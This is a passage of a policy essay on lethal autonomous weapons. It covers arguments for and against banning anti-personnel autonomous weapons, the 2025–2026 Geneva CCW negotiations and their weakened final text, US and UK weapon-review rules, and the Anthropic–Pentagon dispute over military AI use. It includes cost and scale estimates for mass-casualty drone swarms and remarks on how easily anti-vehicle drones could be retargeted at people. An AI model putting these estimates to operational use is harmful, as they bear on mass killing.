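- **Weapons that attack other autonomous weapons.** These include automatic missile defences. Aguirre knows of nobody who wants to ban such defences on ships, but warns that a very effective shield against ballistic missiles could upset nuclear deterrence.

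The quadcopter belongs to the first class, the Harpy and the Ukrainian drone to the second, and the ship's gun roughly to the third.

Aguirre regards anti-personnel weapons as the worst class because a few people could use them to kill a great many. With guns, tanks and aircraft, deaths rise roughly with the number of people fighting. Software would remove that limit. Aguirre supposes that tiny armed drones could be made for $100 each and that half would succeed, so each death would cost $200, which doubles to $400 to cover delivery. Killing 100,000 people would then cost $40 million, and the 200,000 drones needed might fit in one shipping container. Aguirre therefore calls such drones weapons of mass destruction.

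Aguirre also thinks armed forces and terrorists would be more willing to use these drones than nuclear weapons, because the drones would leave buildings intact and could pick out people by uniform, face or ethnic group. That precision would help someone who wanted to murder a particular group as much as a commander who wanted to spare civilians, though precision is usually an argument for autonomous weapons.

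The estimate is speculative. A standard 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, which leaves a third of a litre for each of the 200,000 drones. A drone that small cannot carry much of a battery, so the attacker would have to release the swarm close to its victims. People could also shelter indoors, and the estimate does not account for defences. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* considers a larger catastrophe and lists several conditions for it, including drones that cost less than $1 each and defences that lag behind. Drones that cost $100 each could still cause a massacre, but the paper concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to threaten human survival.

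Other campaigners have drawn the line between attack and defence. *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, written for The Conversation by one of the people behind a 2015 open letter, explains that the letter called for a ban only on offensive autonomous weapons. This exempts the Phalanx, a ship's gun, as FLI's classification does. The two approaches differ on a sentry gun that shoots people who approach a border, because it is defensive but targets people. A ban based on targets addresses the danger to people better, and it avoids arguments about whether a drone that defends a trench by attacking the next one is offensive.

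Some targets are still hard to classify. A profile that matches moving motorcycles describes a vehicle, but a moving motorcycle nearly always has an exposed rider. The ICRC's clause would cover this profile only if lawyers accepted that it "represents" a person.

### Dignity

The dignity argument for banning weapons that target people has four steps:

1. Every person has a worth that others must respect, even in war.
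2. Respecting that worth requires a human being to make the decision to kill a person.
3. An autonomous weapon that targets people reduces them to data such as weight, heat or sound.
4. Killing people this way therefore violates their dignity, even if the strike is accurate and lawful.

Human Rights Watch supports the argument with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and later treaties, which recognise the inherent dignity of every person. It adds that such weapons could be discriminatory, because someone might program them to target people by age, gender or race, or because their algorithms might be biased. The treaties strongly support the claim that everyone has dignity, but they do not establish that a human must decide on each killing, which is the step critics dispute.

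Kyle Bogosian, a former member of a field artillery unit, disputed this step in a 2017 essay against a ban. He disclosed that he had just started work on a research proposal for the US Army. He argues that soldiers learn to fight as a mechanical procedure and memorise rules of engagement, which he likens to an algorithm, rather than reflecting on the ethics of each killing. Infantry often fire at positions to keep the enemy down, without aiming at any individual. In an artillery strike, an observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, and gun crews carry out the order. Nobody in this chain stops to consider whether the killing is moral. Bogosian concludes that if the absence of such reflection makes killing by machine wrong, killing by soldiers is not really any better.

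This is a serious reply to anyone who thinks soldiers normally see their enemies face to face. But the people in the artillery chain have still judged that a particular place contains enemy forces at a particular time, and any of them can refuse an order that looks wrong. An autonomous weapon applies its profile to people whom nobody has assessed. Bogosian's description may also show that war often fails to respect dignity, but that doesn't justify respecting it even less.

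The argument has another weakness. An autonomous weapon that destroys a tank kills the crew without any person deciding on their deaths, and neither FLI nor the ICRC would ban it for that reason. Their defenders can reply that the weapon classifies the tank and does not reduce the crew to data. The machine does work differently in that respect, but the difference would probably mean little to the crew. Anyone who finds the dignity argument compelling therefore has grounds for banning more weapons than the ICRC proposes.

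### The wounded and the surrendering

The legal argument does not depend on a theory of dignity:

1. The law protects civilians and soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.
2. Whether someone has this protection depends on behaviour and circumstances that can change within seconds.
3. In realistic combat, an autonomous weapon cannot recognise those changes reliably enough.
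4. Case-by-case rules will not prevent the resulting violations, because commanders cannot predict before launch who will surrender or be wounded.
5. States should therefore ban autonomous weapons that target people.

The ICRC is also concerned that if armed forces develop these weapons, police may use them too. Human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A weapon that fires when a person matches a profile would probably break that rule, because nobody would have tried anything else first.

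The main reply is that machines could spare more people than soldiers do. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, which supports a ban, reports Evan Ackerman's version. Ackerman thought that nobody could stop armed robots from arriving, and that people should ask whether the robots could perform better in combat than armed humans. If they could, a ban would lead to more deaths. Arkin's arguments about fear, anger and self-protection also support this reply.

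"Precision" can mean hitting the person aimed at or aiming at the right person. A small autonomous drone can hit its target without destroying the house next door, which is a clear advantage over an artillery shell, but the legal argument is about whether it chooses the right target. A piloted drone with the same warhead has the same advantage over artillery and lets a person watch for signs of surrender. The claim that a ban would lead to more civilian deaths is therefore strongest when jamming makes piloting impossible and the army would otherwise use artillery. Even then, the army may be able to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, wait, or call off the attack.

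Better recognition software could eventually make the third step false. Supporters of a ban could accept this and still want one now, with a procedure for revising it if independent tests show that machines recognise surrender as well as careful soldiers do. Such a revision would be incompatible with the dignity argument.

### Proliferation

The ICRC also points to experience with other weapons, which states and armed groups have acquired, modified and misused. The argument for a ban runs as follows:

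1. Small anti-personnel drones need only cheap parts, many of them civilian.
2. If armed forces develop and manufacture such drones, other states, armed groups and criminals will obtain some of them.
3. Drones that pick out people by appearance are especially useful for assassination, terrorism and attacks on ethnic groups.
4. A ban would leave fewer of these drones to obtain.

However, cheap civilian parts also make it harder for a ban to work, because a group that can buy the parts and adapt public software does not need to steal a weapon from an army. A murderer can pilot a drone by hand or use a gun. These objections to a ban are convincing for single killings but less so for mass attacks. Five people can pilot about five drones at a time, while an attack with 5,000 drones would need autonomy and something close to industrial production. A ban on military production could make such an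 attack harder, although it could not stop amateurs.

Bogosian doubts that states would obey. He describes the research on arms control as mixed and says that agreements seem to work only as long as the weapons are not vital to national security. Supporters point to earlier bans. The Conversation reports that states have destroyed 46 million anti-personnel mines since the 1997 ban, and that no army is known to use blinding lasers on the battlefield today, although China and the United States had developed them before a ban took effect in 1998. Human Rights Watch adds that bans create a stigma, which can influence armed groups and states that have not joined.

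The laser ban shows that states can give up a weapon before anyone has used it in war, but their armies lost little by giving up lasers. Mines are harder to give up because they help to hold a border. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Their decision fits Bogosian's claim better than the number of destroyed mines does. Giving up anti-personnel drones may prove more like giving up mines than lasers, especially for a country short of soldiers.

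The ICRC's proposed clause also has a gap, because it prohibits states from developing or using the weapons but does not mention selling or transferring them. A state that had already developed an anti-personnel drone could argue that exporting it was still legal, unless another article prohibited transfers.

### Soldiers' lives and the risk of war

Bogosian also argues against a ban because machines could save soldiers' lives by replacing them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that replacing soldiers would make it politically easier to start wars. Bogosian finds it troubling to keep soldiers in danger to restrain politicians, and notes that the same reasoning would also justify opposing body armour and medics.

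He tried to estimate when deaths from the extra wars would outnumber the lives saved. If civilians make up half of the deaths in war, as he assumed, replacing every soldier with a machine would halve the deaths in each war, so total deaths would rise only if the number of equally destructive wars more than doubled. In his own model of how governments weigh the costs of war, robots increase total casualties only if governments regard the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines as more than a third of the total cost of war. He thinks robots could increase or reduce total casualties, doing more good in wars of national defence and more harm in foreign interventions.

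Aguirre adds the risk that a conflict becomes nuclear. Suppose that N soldiers would die in a conventional war, that a nuclear war would kill M people, and that the probability of escalation is p with soldiers and q with machines. The expected deaths are

N + pM with soldiers, and qM with machines.

Machines therefore lead to more deaths on average if q − p is greater than N/M. If N is 50,000 and M is one billion, the threshold is 0.00005, so if one extra conventional war in every 20,000 escalated to nuclear war, it would cancel out the soldiers' lives saved.

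The calculation depends on the assumption that machines make escalation more likely. Aguirre expects this because of the risk of flash wars. Bogosian accepts that machines react faster, but argues that a clash causes less anger if it destroys only machines, and that a government can pay compensation for them. If he is right, q could be lower than p, and machines would save lives on both counts, but nobody has measured either probability.

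This dispute matters less to a ban on targeting people than it seems to. An autonomous weapon that sinks a warship could start a war more easily than a quadcopter that hunts infantry, and the ICRC would allow the anti-ship weapon under conditions. Remotely controlled weapons also keep soldiers out of danger, as Bogosian points out, so a ban on autonomy would not restore the political risk of going to war. People who worry mainly about escalation have more reason to regulate the speed and behaviour of weapons used against military objects than to ban weapons that target people.

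### Can a ban survive a software update?

The technology in autonomous weapons has many civilian uses, and critics worry that a ban would either hinder those uses or fail to stop the weapons. Human Rights Watch replies that earlier treaties solved this problem by defining the weapon by its purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits toxic chemicals intended as weapons and protects the peaceful chemical trade. Under the ban on blinding laser weapons, surgeons can still correct eyesight with lasers and armed forces can still use them against equipment. A treaty could likewise ban drones that hunt people without restricting cameras, processors or the delivery drones that use them.

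Conversion from one weapon to another is harder to deal with. An anti-vehicle drone and an anti-personnel drone may have the same airframe, camera and warhead, and differ only in their software's list of targets. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia carried such a list. Adding people to it might take an engineer very little time, since ordinary image-recognition software can already detect them. A treaty cannot simply ban that ability, because a drone that aborts its attack when civilians are near the target has to recognise people, and the same function could direct the drone towards them.

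The "designed or used" wording in the ICRC's clause gives a partial answer. A soldier who loads the new list and launches the drone at people would break the rule, whatever the drone's designers had intended. The ban would then work much like the rule against killing prisoners, which armed forces uphold through orders, training and punishment even though every soldier carries a weapon that could be used to kill one. Verification would be difficult because outsiders would struggle to detect a conversion in advance, but engineers and commanders would still know what they must refuse to do.

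The ban would provide less protection against a government that decided to break it. A state with 10,000 anti-vehicle drones could convert them to the banned use within days, and would be most tempted to do so when it was losing a war. States that fear this will want to keep the same option, though they might not if the weapon took years to build.

Some permitted weapons are much harder than others to convert for use against people. The Harpy homes in on radar signals, which people don't emit, so it would need a different sensor as well as new software. A ship's gun that tracks fast objects by radar would also need substantial changes, and it can't leave the ship. A camera-guided drone would not need a new sensor or other substantial changes. States could therefore strengthen a ban by applying stricter rules to autonomous weapons with cameras or heat sensors, even when their official targets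 are vehicles. Such rules would affect many of the cheap drones that Ukraine and Russia now rely on, so both countries would have strong reasons to object.

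## What states agreed in Geneva in 2026

States in the Geneva talks tried to combine human oversight, limits on use and technical requirements in one document. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which all 128 parties can take part, worked on it from 2024 to 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the final session's first day, records that the group's task was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be anything from a treaty to voluntary guidelines, so states could work on the content before deciding whether it would bind them. Because the group worked by consensus, any state could block a clause.

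### The draft of December 2025

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if an operator has set its target parameters, or if it can be used without killing anyone. The text therefore covers the Harpy, even though its makers or users choose which radar signals it looks for, and a ship's gun that automatically fires at missiles, which carry no people. States could still change the wording or exclude certain systems later.

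Most of the prohibitions repeat existing law. States may not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be used lawfully. They also may not direct autonomous weapons at civilians, or use them if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. Under one clause, states also "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, except the few they need for training and developing countermeasures. The draft does not ban weapons that target people. A quadcopter that hunts soldiers would be allowed if it had a lawful use and its users could limit its effects.

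Paragraph 7 of Box III, the draft's third part, contains the practical content. It lists five ways to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The table sorts the five ways by what they rely on.

| Measure | What it relies on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations and due regard for ethics | Human oversight | Whether anyone has to watch the attack |
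| Limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects | Restriction | How long, how large and how many |
| Keep the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in real time | Technical constraint, with human oversight of changes | What counts as significant |
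| Make sure that the weapon can be deactivated in time, or give it a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it | Human oversight, technical constraint or both | Which of them a given weapon needs |
| Keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects | Restriction | What counts as a military object |

The choice between deactivation and self-destruction matters most for weapons that lose their radio link. A Harpy that nobody can recall could meet this measure if it self-destructed at the end of its search, but nobody could stop it from attacking the wrong radar before then.

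The last measure is also loosely worded, because it refers to "military objects", which is not the standard legal term. The ICRC cites it as a restriction to military objectives by nature, which would exclude a civilian lorry carrying ammunition, but a government could argue that such a lorry is a military object.

The draft's prohibitions are absolute but mostly restate existing law. All five measures, which would have been new to armed forces, are things that states "should" do. Under another clause, states "must" take the measures into account when they design, develop and use the weapons, which is a weaker duty than carrying them out.

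The remaining parts cover what happens before and after an attack. States should review the legality of new weapons, and repeat the review after any change that significantly affects how a weapon finds and attacks targets. They should test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators in the weapons' limits, provide understandable displays and reduce automation bias. The Patriot crews of 2003 lacked many of these safeguards. The draft sets no failure rates or minimum times for operators to review targets, so an armed force could comply fully and still give an operator six seconds per target.

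### What had changed by July

The chair circulated a revised text on 5 June and included it in a draft final report on 7 July. According to the ICRC, the restriction to military objectives by nature had disappeared, but the July draft required the weapons' identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable. It also required traceability, which lets investigators reconstruct what a weapon did, and explainability, which lets people understand why. Brazil said in September that all the earlier versions had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability. The December draft does not contain those words, although it includes a request that states make sure people understand a weapon's capabilities and limits.

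The summer draft replaced some restrictions on targets with technical requirements. It would have let commanders attack a wider range of objects but required engineers to show that the weapon behaved dependably. This is a poor trade-off for a drone that finds lorries by camera, because even a perfectly predictable drone cannot distinguish a lorry carrying soldiers from one carrying furniture.

The July draft did not ban weapons that target people. The ICRC asked states to add a ban, but considered the draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations as it stood. In its statement to the final session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch likewise urged states to adopt the draft and leave such additions to the negotiations. Both evidently expected states to weaken the text if they reopened it.

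### Which weapons count

At the final session, which opened on 31 August, delegates argued at length over paragraph 25, which characterises the weapons. The chair suggested adding that they engage targets "with lethal force". According to the United Nations transcript for 1 September, Israel and Greece supported the addition, while Belgium objected that it could exclude cyber weapons and weapons designed to injure without killing. Norway and Canada preferred "force" without "lethal".

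A harder dispute concerned weapons whose targets a person has chosen. The working text excluded a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". The chair proposed that they must also have determined the moment of engagement. China objected that armies have used passively triggered weapons since the First World War, and that their operators cannot know in advance when they will go off, so the addition would classify many ordinary weapons as autonomous. Israel argued that what matters is who chooses the target. Britain suggested referring to the "circumstances" of the engagement, but Singapore pointed out that commanders can only anticipate those, not determine them in advance, since the weather may change and the enemy may move.

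Norway gave examples of how it understood the exclusion. One enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target, and a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group because the tanks are together in space and time. Three enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield are not a group, even if the operator has named each of them.

The United Nations transcript for 4 September shows that the chair recorded the group's understanding of the paragraph hours before states adopted the report. Whether a weapon is covered depends on its capability, regardless of what its designers intended. A specific group is one that the personnel themselves have identified, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system picks objects within it, the system is covered.

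This is close to the Pentagon's distinction between a specific group and a type of target, and it has the same weakness. The swarm that a brigade sends after a tank formation is excluded at launch, but it is unclear from the chair's statement whether it stays excluded once the tanks have scattered. On Norway's reading, the tanks would no longer be a group, so the swarm would become an autonomous weapon in mid-flight. A Hornet that can search for its own targets seems to be covered because of that capability, but excluded on missions where an operator marks the vehicle, so the agreed measures would apply to the same drone only some of the time.

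### The final text

The chair had circulated another revision on 3 September, without the clause on manufacture, stockpiling and transfer. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the clause's removal, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk that weapons are diverted to other users. Switzerland called the revision the minimum basis for continuing and warned that further cuts could jeopardize the whole package.

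There were further cuts. On Friday evening the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and states adopted the report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. The UN's disarmament office lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). The details of its wording given here are second-hand, taken from Human Rights Watch and from delegates' remarks in unofficial transcripts made by speech-recognition software.

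The adopted report still contains a characterisation, some prohibitions and measures to reduce risk and bias. States also affirmed that they cannot transfer accountability to a machine. The report now describes the human role as "control and human judgment". In 2025 the United States objected that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term that international humanitarian law does not require, and opposed combining the two ideas "in a single package", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The new wording partly meets that objection. Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" attached to both nouns, but Greece accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

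Delegates discussed the result at a preparatory meeting the following week. In the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Italy describes the control as "exercised directly or indirectly". If that description is right, limits that people set before launch probably count as control, and a Harpy without a radio link is more likely to be acceptable than under the December wording.

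Human Rights Watch and the delegations named these losses:

- references to the weapons' design and development
- ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
- the prohibition on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit
- human authorisation of material changes to a weapon's mission or targets
- legal reviews of weapons after modification.

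Human Rights Watch adds that the text refers only to IHL and no longer to international law in general. The chair's summary uses the slightly broader phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict". Under either wording, the elements would do little about police use, a concern that was one of the ICRC's reasons for wanting a ban on weapons that target people.

The group seems to have dropped some of these clauses very late. Turkey was still commenting on the paragraph about mission parameters on Friday, a few hours before adoption. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The United States said instead that the group had run out of time to agree on matters such as when to review a modified weapon.

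### What the cuts did to the balance

The negotiations weakened technical constraints the most. The December draft would have prevented a weapon from changing its own mission, and the July draft would have required dependable and traceable behaviour, but neither provision survived. Some built-in limits may remain, since nobody listed the self-destruction and deactivation mechanisms among the provisions lost.

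The limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks probably also survived in some form, because no delegation mentioned losing them. But the limit to military objects and the clause on manufacture and transfer disappeared, which weakened the restrictions. The ICRC complained that the report recalls general principles of IHL without giving the specific operational guidance that makers and users of these weapons need. Norway observed that states still have to decide where the limits of acceptable autonomy lie.

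The text preserves human oversight better than the other approaches, at least as a principle, so it relies on the approach that failed in the Patriot shootdowns. Oversight also depends on the deleted technical requirements. A commander who sends a munition beyond radio range exercises judgement before launch, but that judgement is of little use if the munition behaves unpredictably. The text also affirms that people remain accountable, which is hard to apply after a wrongful strike without a record of what the weapon detected and who set its parameters.

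The deletions do limited damage because the elements are not binding and, as Panama stressed, cannot weaken states' existing duties. The ICRC holds that existing law already forbids weapons whose effects nobody can limit, whether or not the report repeats the prohibition. The deletions matter more for requirements that existing law does not spell out, such as traceability and explanations that an operator can understand.

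### Flexibility or binding rules

The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, and the United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement. Human Rights Watch says both countries were among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

Russia argued at the preparatory meeting that IHL already applies in full to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and said it sees no convincing argument for imposing additional restrictions in advance. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm that IHL is meant to prevent. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its forms and methods. Two armies could then operate the same quadcopter in very different ways and both claim that it was under human control.

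The United States was more open to further work. It praised the characterisation and the paragraphs on control and judgement, and asked for a mandate of several years for experts to work out how existing rules apply. It also suggested subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. This approach would produce more detail than Russia's, but more slowly than supporters of a treaty want.

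Turkey put its reservations on record before joining the consensus. It reads each "must" in the text as a reminder of duties a state already has. For Turkey, these exclude the duties in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty with detailed rules on attacks, because it never joined that treaty. It does not accept that control and human judgement require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, and it rejects any reading that would oblige states to share source code or training data. Turkey also opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument.

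India wanted to protect legitimate research and avoid stigmatising new technology. Singapore shares the hope for binding rules, but argued that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states that make and operate these weapons stayed out.

Supporters of a treaty replied that more discussion would not settle the remaining disagreements. Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. Mexico, Ireland and Brazil argued that the group had finished its 2023 task and that negotiation had to come next. Norway recalled that states had supplemented earlier CCW negotiations on explosive remnants of war with meetings of technical experts. That precedent weakens part of the American case, because experts could refine the details during negotiations instead of beforehand.

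Singapore's argument is harder to answer, since a treaty without Russia and the United States would not cover many of the most advanced weapons. Accepting it would also let the few states with such weapons decide the timing of a treaty, and they have little reason to hurry.

In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. By the end of the session, Human Rights Watch reported 76 such states, including 70 parties. That is 55% of the 128 parties, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority cannot force a decision.

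The UN General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote. Its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), adopted on 1 December, called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". According to Stop Killer Robots, 156 states supported it. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Such votes put pressure on the Geneva talks but cannot give them a mandate.

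### The Review Conference

The CCW's parties met from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The proposal failed, and early on 21 November states agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

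The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, Anews reports. A binding protocol to the CCW is one option. This mandate goes further than the 2023 one, which only allowed the group to formulate elements, but it does not settle the main dispute over whether to choose a protocol or something weaker. The group decides by consensus, so Russia or Turkey can block a recommendation for a protocol.

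Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, though she acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. She urged countries to start work the following Monday. But the ICRC regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity, and Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, said that states had postponed the problem for another two years. Advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction that week.

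Nakamitsu's description is fair by the standard of the old mandate, but so is the critics', given how quickly armed forces are adopting the weapons. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. If the experts fail to agree by 2028, supporters of a treaty could try to negotiate one outside the CCW, where no single state could veto it. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and even South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen the divisions.

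## Who enforces the limits, and how compliance could be checked

Until states agree on binding rules, the armed force that owns an autonomous weapon sets most of the limits on it, and someone has to make sure the force follows them. The state can police itself, the company that supplies the software can attach conditions to the sale, and other states can demand proof that the force is complying. Suppliers and other states are more independent than a state judging its own conduct, but they know much less about the facts.

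### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I requires any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Military lawyers usually carry out this review. They ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it is indiscriminate by nature and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. They may approve it with conditions.

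Lawyers reviewing a munition like the Harpy would need test results showing how often it confuses civilian radars with military ones, including in cluttered surroundings and against decoys. They might approve it over open sea and require a much smaller search area on land. They could also approve a quadcopter that targets people, but only for use against soldiers in places that civilians had left long ago. Commanders would then have to respect that condition, because the review does not examine individual attacks.

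Each state chooses its own procedure for reviewing new weapons and does not have to publish the result, so other governments cannot tell a careful review from a formality. A software update can also change what a weapon recognises after the review, and negotiators in Geneva dropped the clause on repeating the review after such changes. Several states that build these weapons, including the United States, Israel and Turkey, never joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires the reviews. The United States reviews new weapons anyway under its own policy, which it can change on its own.

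Lawyers also need time to review a weapon. On 28 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo on counter-drone weapons under which legal reviews should take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the necessary information. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may well be enough to review a gun that shoots at small unmanned aircraft, but it would be short for a weapon that recognises vehicles or people by camera, which the memo does not cover.

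### The American approval process

In addition to the legal review, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it, unless an exemption applies. The officials consider, among other things, whether commanders can exercise appropriate judgement over the weapon and whether engineers have tested it realistically.

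Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against objects.

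A ship's anti-missile gun therefore avoids the review, and so would an American version of the Ukrainian drone that follows a marked vehicle. The Harpy and the quadcopter would both need approval, so the review focuses on the harder cases. But as *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out, the 2012 version of the policy neither prohibited autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 version kept that approach.

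The deputy secretary of defence can also waive most of the review, though not the legal part, "in cases of urgent military need". A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to Breaking Defense (2023), which inferred that either no proposed weapon met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, confirmed in 2022 that no part of the department had ever triggered the full process. Another possible explanation is that developers design their weapons to fit an exemption. In that case the directive restrains developers even without a review, but it also gives them an incentive to stretch the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

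The directive seems to be unchanged as of early December 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Almost two weeks after the deadline, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 text as the department's rule, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement since. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so public documents may not show every change.

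Congress may put parts of the process into law, which would make them harder for a defence secretary to relax. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence act that a Senate committee finished in June. It would require weapons to have a means of intervention, fail-safe mechanisms and records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target. A repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* objects that the text still does not explain what the required human judgement would look like. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* indicates that the two chambers were still negotiating the final act late in the year.

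### How well the Pentagon follows its own guidelines

In an October 2026 audit for Congress, the GAO questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about six "responsible AI" tenets from 2021, which encourage oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February.

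The audit suggests that guidelines have little effect when few people have the job of explaining them. Its sample of ten projects is small and includes surveillance and decision tools as well as weapons, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The tenets are also weaker than Directive 3000.09 because they come from a memo rather than a formal instruction. The audit therefore does not show that anyone broke the rules on autonomous weapons.

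### The British standard

Britain accepts the word "control", which the United States avoids. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, British defence rules from November 2024 require "appropriate human oversight", and in its wider doctrine Britain promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain has also joined Additional Protocol I, so its weapon reviews are a legal duty and not just a policy.

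The British and American policies may differ little in practice. If a British commander wanted to launch a munition that nobody could recall, the ministry would have to explain how this counted as human control, whereas for a similar American launch the Pentagon would only have to show that people had exercised appropriate judgement. But the ministry could argue that carefully choosing the area and duration before launch was enough human involvement to be "context-appropriate". Neither policy gives outsiders a way to check such claims.

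### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI software might refuse to let an armed force use it in autonomous weapons. Such a refusal became a public dispute in 2026. Liang reports that on 9 January Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

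According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence but argued that the most advanced AI systems are not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous ones. His objection concerned the technology's current reliability, so it left room for such weapons later.

The government argues in the June memorandum that soldiers must be sure their tools will work when they need them, and that accountability belongs to the military chain of command. On this view, a supplier that can veto a lawful mission has a power that voters never gave it. The argument is strong against a company that might switch off a system during a battle, but weaker against one that states its limits before signing a contract, because the Pentagon can then buy elsewhere.

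The Pentagon went beyond buying elsewhere and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Liang calls its measures against the company in February and March "unprecedented coercive actions". Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

The June memorandum then turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, report that observers largely see the memorandum as a response to the Anthropic case. Even if Anthropic won completely in court, it would still be subject to the wider rule against suppliers that restrict how the government uses their models.

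In late February, OpenAI agreed to let its models be used for "all lawful purposes", but its published terms excluded directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. It also said its models would run only on cloud servers, not on devices such as drones. The first limit excludes little, because the department's directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

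### What a supplier can prevent

A contract term that forbids a use does not physically prevent it. To enforce the term, the supplier has to learn of a breach and then act on it. Learning of a breach is difficult if the model runs on a classified network that the supplier's staff cannot see. Under the June memorandum, agencies must make sure that no company can disable or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval, so the supplier would be left with only a legal claim.

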